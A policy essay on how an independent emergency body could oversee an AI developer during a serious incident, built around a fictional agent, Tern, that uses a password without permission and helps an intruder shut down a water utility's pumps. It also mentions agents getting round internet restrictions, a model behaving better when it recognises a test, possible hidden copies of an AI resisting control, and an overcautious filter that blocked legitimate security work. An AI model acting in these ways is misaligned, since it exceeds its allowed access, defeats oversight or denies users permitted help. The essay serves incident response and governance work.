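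The usual remedy is to rotate people, so an emergency body could move monitors to another developer every year or two. But they would take knowledge of one company's secrets to its competitor, and each new monitor would need months to learn the systems. The body could also ban members and monitors from working for a developer for, say, two years after they leave. This would make favours less tempting, but it would also discourage good candidates, because developers employ most of the experts in the field.

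In the first hours of an incident, ignorance of the systems is probably the greater danger, so people who already know them should advise on whether to restrict the model. Dependence on the company matters more later, when the company is losing money every day and wants the model back. By then, members with fewer ties to the company have had time to examine the evidence, and they should decide whether to restore the model.

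## How would such a body guide a developer through a serious incident?

No frontier developer is known to have let an outside body guide it through a serious incident, so this example uses a fictional developer, Calder, and its model, Tern. Tern is an agent that carries out long tasks on customers' computers. About 300 hospitals use it to schedule beds, order supplies and draft letters. Thousands of firms also depend on it, and two cloud companies run copies for their own customers. One Friday night, a security company warns Calder that Tern seems to have helped somebody shut down a water utility's pumps.

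### Proposals that Calder could use

*The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident* (Xiyue, 2026) divides the response into four overlapping periods. In the first six hours, the developer preserves the evidence, before a convenient explanation becomes the official one. By the end of the first day, it has ranked the possible explanations, and an independent evaluator has begun to check them. On the second day, experts assess what happened and government officials decide what to do. The third day is mostly for informing the public.

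Xiyue calls this an early-stage proposal, but the order of work is sensible. The weak point is the second day, when Xiyue wants officials to decide because technical expertise cannot settle which trade-offs society should accept. The principle is good, but the officials may lack the legal power to act, and a day is a long time to wait if the developer has not already paused the model. The proposal also ends at 72 hours, without describing how a model returns to use.

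Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, borrows from the banking rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis. The proposed system has two layers. In the first, a government clearinghouse receives reports of dangerous behaviour and passes them to standing groups of experts, who have playbooks ready and are independent of the company concerned. The second layer requires stronger safeguards for riskier models. One of its measures multiplies the computing power used to train a model (*C*) by two scores between 0 and 1, for how autonomously it can act (*A*) and how widely it reaches (*R*):

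risk = *C* × *A* × *R*

Suppose Tern scores 0.8 for autonomy and 0.5 for reach, for a result of 0.4*C*. If switching off its agent tools lowered the autonomy score to 0.2, the result would fall to 0.1*C*, a quarter of the original, and no hospital would lose the model entirely. The formula is useful for comparing limits on functions with limits on users, but in an emergency the scores would be little better than guesses. Mehta acknowledges that such figures could give false assurance, and has not tested the system.

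Mehta's system would also cover only models that developers use internally, so Tern would fall outside it. It would start as a voluntary pilot, run by US agencies that have no mandate to collect incident reports. Mehta is unusually frank that a government coordinator might spy on developers or punish ones it dislikes, and suggests limits on how the coordinator may use their data. The most useful idea for Calder is an emergency shutdown plan modelled on banks' "living wills", because writing one reveals who depends on the model.

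The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* summarises a private meeting of 36 experts in December 2025. They found that many organisations have never tested their response plans, and that staff forget their training or it goes out of date. The recommendations include emergency powers with explicit thresholds and named leaders. These ideas had notable support at the meeting but not consensus, and The Future Society leaves others to decide what the thresholds should be.

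### A one-page charter

Calder adopted its charter a year before the incident and made it binding through a golden share held by an independent trust. The body has five members, all from outside the company.

1. Triggers. The body convenes when there is credible evidence that a Calder model has contributed to a death, disrupted critical infrastructure or escaped its operators' control. Nobody has to prove the cause first. Any two members can also convene it over a danger that is not on the list. Chatham House recommends defining triggers in advance, and the open clause allows for surprises such as the message board that OpenAI's agents built.
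2. Invocation. Calder's incident commander, its chief executive or any two members can invoke emergency powers. Calder must report a possible trigger within an hour. Employees, cloud hosts and victims can call the body directly, because Hugging Face noticed the attack by OpenAI's agents before OpenAI did.
3. Quorum. Two members can impose a restriction for 48 hours. Anything longer needs four members present and three votes, and a longer full withdrawal needs four votes. Deputies in other time zones cover nights and weekends, as Arbitrum's council tries to do. Members with a conflict of interest stand aside, a rule Mehta also proposes for company staff.
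4. Evidence. Members and their evaluators can read logs, test the model and question staff. The time limit on a restriction stops running while Calder withholds evidence. METR and Redwood Research changed their view of the Hugging Face attack considerably once OpenAI gave them fuller data.
5. Measures. The body can limit users or functions, move customers to an older model or withdraw the model. It must choose the mildest measure likely to contain the danger, as California's panel recommends for state officials. Like the Ethereum Name Service's council, it can block but not build, so it cannot alter a model or order a release.
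6. Expiry. Restrictions after the first 48 hours last up to 14 days and are renewable. The World Health Organization's emergency recommendations also lapse unless somebody extends them. A full withdrawal that expires becomes a limit on functions, so that a deadlocked vote cannot put a dangerous model back into full use.
7. Dissent. Members write down their first opinions before they discuss the case. The record includes the minority's reasons and any objection from the chief executive, but Calder must comply in the meantime. Xiyue likewise wants disagreements to stay in the final report.
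8. Publication. The body issues a public notice within 72 hours and its full decision within 14 days. It can withhold a detail only because of a specific risk, and must review that choice later. The first rule answers complaints about unexplained actions like Arbitrum's April freeze, and the second comes from Xiyue.
9. Rescission. Every restriction lasting more than 48 hours must state what would end it and who will run the tests. The body decides whether Calder has met the conditions. The government's order against Fable 5 set no such conditions.

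Calder cannot change the charter during an incident. This restriction matters because companies do revise their safety promises. Zhang and colleagues note that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped a commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, citing collective action problems.

### Hours 0 to 6: acting before anyone knows the cause

At nine on Friday evening, 60,000 homes have no water. Calder knows that commands in the utility's logs match sessions on one customer's Tern account, but doesn't know why. A criminal may have tricked Tern into helping, Tern may have gone beyond a legitimate task, or an intruder may have stolen the customer's login to hide their identity.

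Calder's incident commander suspends the account, preserves the logs, records which version of Tern was running and calls the utility. The commander doesn't need the body's permission for any of this. The commander alerts the body at 9.40. Two members join a call at 10.30, and the commander asks them whether blocking one account is enough.

Uncertainty about the cause can paralyse a response. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises in which American officials and analysts faced a huge cyberattack of unknown origin. The participants wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI agent. They also looked for "no-regret" steps that would make sense in every case, and the two members do the same.

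Blocking the account will not help if the fault is in Tern itself. The developer could restrict access to vetted users, as Tech Policy Press (2024) suggested for a cyberattack whose perpetrators the developer cannot identify, but that would cut off thousands of firms. It could switch to an older model, but nobody has checked whether that model has the same fault. Withdrawing Tern entirely would stop bed scheduling in 300 hospitals on a Friday night.

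At one in the morning, the members impose two limits for 48 hours. Tern may not log in to or run commands on other organisations' computers, and it must refuse any request that contains attack code. Hospitals can still use Tern for bed scheduling and letters, but have to order supplies by telephone. The record lists observations separately from interpretations, and gives the members' names, their reasons and the time.

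Calder sends the same instructions to the two cloud companies. One applies them within two hours because its contract requires it. The other has an older contract without that clause and wants its lawyers to review the request first. The body has no power over either company.

### Hours 6 to 24: a mistake and a test

By Saturday morning the utility's staff have restarted the pumps by hand, but an intruder may still be in the network. The utility's security team normally uses Tern to sort through its logs. The body's second limit, which was supposed to protect the utility's people, now makes Tern refuse because the logs are full of attack commands.

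This is a realistic mistake. When Hugging Face investigated the break-in of July 2026, its staff wanted AI models to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) recounts that commercial models refused because the material looked like an attack, so the team used a model it could run on its own computers.

The utility calls the body directly at six. By eight the members have lifted the second limit for security teams whose identity Calder can confirm by phone. A criminal might pose as one of these teams, so Calder's staff review the teams' sessions. The record includes the original decision, the fact that it lasted seven hours, and the question the members should have asked on Friday: who would be worse off if Tern refused such requests?

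Meanwhile, Calder says in its first report that the customer probably misused Tern. This may be true, but it is also the explanation that suits Calder best. Under Xiyue's rule, the developer should not certify its own account, so the body's evaluators rebuild the utility's system on isolated computers and give Tern the customer's task 40 times. In six runs, Tern finds a password in a shared folder and uses it without permission. The older model does not do this in any of its 40 runs.

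The older model is therefore probably safer, but 40 clean runs don't rule out a misuse rate of several percent. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no misuse in 40 independent runs is (1 − *p*)⁴⁰, which is still about 5% when *p* is 7%.

The evaluators also ask how much Tern contributed. The Paris Peace Forum (2026) argues that policymakers should already assume attackers use AI, and should ask how much capability it gives them. The utility's team thinks that before Tern did anything, the intruder was in the office network but could not reach the pumps.

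### Hours 24 to 72: the chief executive disagrees

All five members meet on Sunday evening, a few hours before the first restriction expires. They have to decide whether to lift it, extend it or replace it with something stronger.

Calder's chief executive wants to restore Tern's tools to business customers, with a new monitor that alerts staff when Tern uses a password nobody gave it. The chief executive has a serious argument. Laboratory tests differ from hospital use, the customer had left the password unsecured, and nurses have spent the weekend ordering supplies by telephone. The chief executive adds that competitors' agents probably behave the same way. The evaluators have tested two of them, and both misused the password in a few runs.

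Anthropic made a similar comparison in the Fable 5 dispute, but the argument is weaker here. Tern may have misused the password without anyone asking it to, and Calder can prevent that in its own product whatever its competitors do. The members decide to warn the competitors. They also doubt that the monitor would help much, because staff might not read the alert until after Tern had used the password.

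Only two members vote for full withdrawal, which needs four votes. The body then votes four to one to move all agent work to the older model for up to 14 days, while Tern continues to draft letters and answer questions. The older model can order supplies, so the hospitals get that function back. The dissenting member would have kept the existing limits, because switching models also carries risks for hospitals. The chief executive calls the decision wrong and writes an objection for publication, but carries out the decision.

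*Who Can Say No?* (2026) asks developers to name the person or body that can stop a system, not just recommend stopping it, and whoever is accountable for keeping it running after a serious warning. Calder's record lists each member's name and vote. The paper also praises the rule for rocket launches that a single "no-go" from any station holds the launch. That rule suits a rocket on the ground, but it would cause too many false alarms for a model that hospitals are already using.

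The members can restrict Tern, but only officials can decide whether to order other companies to act or to involve foreign governments. Calder and the body therefore brief the national cybersecurity agency on Saturday night. The agency warns other utilities with the same remote-access equipment and tells them which settings to check. The second cloud company's customers still have the full version of Tern until Sunday, when the company restricts its copies, 41 hours after the first warning.

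The public notice follows on Monday afternoon. It covers what Calder has restricted, who is investigating and when the next update will come. Technical details go only to people who need them to repair or check systems. The notice doesn't give a cause. The Frontier Model Forum warns that deadlines that assume a finished analysis lead to premature, unreliable reports.

### Days 4 to 30: how Tern returns

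On day 9 the investigators can explain most of what happened. A contractor had asked Tern to repair a broken remote connection at the utility. Tern used the password it found, which opened a route to the pump controls. The intruder, who was already in the office network, found the route and used it. Tern had helped cause the attack without taking orders from the attacker. The investigators still don't know whether the intruder left the password there for an agent to find.

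On the Sunday, the body set three conditions for Tern's return. Tern must ask a person before using any password it was not given. The evaluators must complete 300 varied runs without misuse, a result that would have less than a 5% chance of occurring if the true misuse rate were above 1% (0.99³⁰⁰ is just under 5%). Both cloud companies must show that they can switch to the older model within 30 minutes.

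Calder must also remove the threat before it restores anything. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, warns that relaxing containment before then undoes the progress made, and that an AI system working against its operators might leave dormant copies of itself. There is no sign of that here, but Calder ends all the old agent sessions, replaces every password they used and searches both clouds for anything still running.

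The first corrected version fails testing on day 11 because it misuses a password twice in 300 runs. On day 16, when the restriction is due to expire, the body renews it with the same four votes. A second version passes on day 19. The evaluators can test only the tasks they think of, and a model may behave better if it recognises a test, so the body asks for a gradual return. On day 20 Calder restores the agent tools to 5% of customers, none of them hospitals or utilities. Everyone else gets them back on day 23. After another week without misuse, the body formally ends the restriction.

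Most of these steps have a precedent. In September 2026 OpenAI paused training of its latest models for the second time in three months, after an agent got around the company's internet restrictions (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). OpenAI said it would resume training after confirming that it had closed the gap and doing further security tests, but that it would not resume training the model involved. These conditions were clear, but OpenAI was the judge of whether it had met them.

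Zhang and colleagues recommend ending with a blameless review, which looks for failures without punishing the people involved, so that they speak honestly. Calder's review should also cover the body's own mistake with the filter.

### When the body should stay out

Developers can handle most faults without an outside body. If Tern stops working because a data centre loses power, Calder's engineers should repair it themselves. They can also ban a fraudster without calling anyone. In February 2024, Google paused Gemini's ability to generate images of people because of a fairly minor fault, which it could handle alone. If the body met over every such problem, its members would soon stop answering emergency calls.

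The body is also too slow when minutes matter. Calder's body took four hours to impose its first limits. For accidents in which AI systems act too fast for people to intervene, Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers like the ones that halt trading on stock exchanges. The body can approve the breakers' settings beforehand and review each use afterwards.

Automatic stops also need testing. One failed during an OpenAI training run in September, and the resulting confusion delayed a manual stop until about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

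At the other extreme, stopping an AI system that was deliberately resisting control might require shutting down networks or power supplies. Gruetzemacher would leave such steps to governments, under national security procedures. Five advisers to one company should not have the power to cut off a city's electricity. They should pass on what they know and help the company carry out the government's instructions.

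### Rehearsing an emergency

Calder could not have assembled two members in 50 minutes on a Friday night without practice. Drills are mandatory and routine in aviation and nuclear power, as The Future Society points out, but not in AI. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends exercises that test how developers and the organisations using their models work together. It also recommends tools for returning to a version of a model known to be safe.

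A tabletop discussion takes little effort and can show whether people agree on who decides, but not whether the older model works with a hospital's software. Calder should therefore sometimes actually switch a few willing customers to that model. It should also call members without warning at a weekend and ask both cloud companies to apply a restriction within a set time. In the constructed incident, one such drill would have exposed the gap in the second company's contract.

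Exercises should test judgement as well as speed. The organisers could leave a crucial log out of the briefing and see whether any member asks for it. Some exercises should be false alarms, because members who only rehearse real disasters will learn to always vote for a shutdown. Mehta suggests measuring how long people take to assess a report, how many adopt the recommended protections, how long an intruder remains in the system and how good the disclosures are. Calder should also count the legitimate users each restriction blocks, since that was its body's mistake.

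The most relevant published results come from exercises for governments. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes three, one each in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet ministers whose government had backed FlowGPT, a fictional model that criminals were using for cyberattacks. Without agreed thresholds, the officials spent time debating what kind of crisis they were in. They also had to rely on the developer's assessment of its own model, which they could not check. The officials found specific advice for the most exposed organisations more useful than broad warnings or silence, which is why the agency in Calder's case tells utilities which settings to check.

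The second half of the European exercise introduced an equally capable model that anyone could download. The officials then lost most of their influence, because no company could switch the model off.

Participants in the American exercises that Smith and colleagues ran in 2025 wanted to shut down only the riskiest systems, but did not know which systems those were or what side effects a shutdown would have. This supports Mehta's case for mapping dependencies in advance. About two-thirds of the 50 participants were analysts rather than current or former officials, so the results are better evidence of what a plan should contain than of how a government would behave. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger series of exercises, with 119 participants, about an AI-generated virus that escapes by accident.

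Companies publish much less. In June 2024 Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia joined the US government's first exercise on an AI security incident, but the organisers did not disclose what the incident was, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reports that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies have been privately rehearsing the aftermath of a catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack. OpenAI confirmed that it holds preparedness exercises, and Anthropic declined to comment.

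Much of that planning concerns the political backlash and how to educate members of Congress. It would be more useful to know whether the companies have practised withdrawing a model that hospitals depend on. None of these published exercises compared a developer's decisions with and without an outside body. A developer could make that comparison fairly cheaply by giving two teams the same invented incident and letting only one consult outsiders. It could then compare how quickly each team contained the danger and how many legitimate users each cut off.
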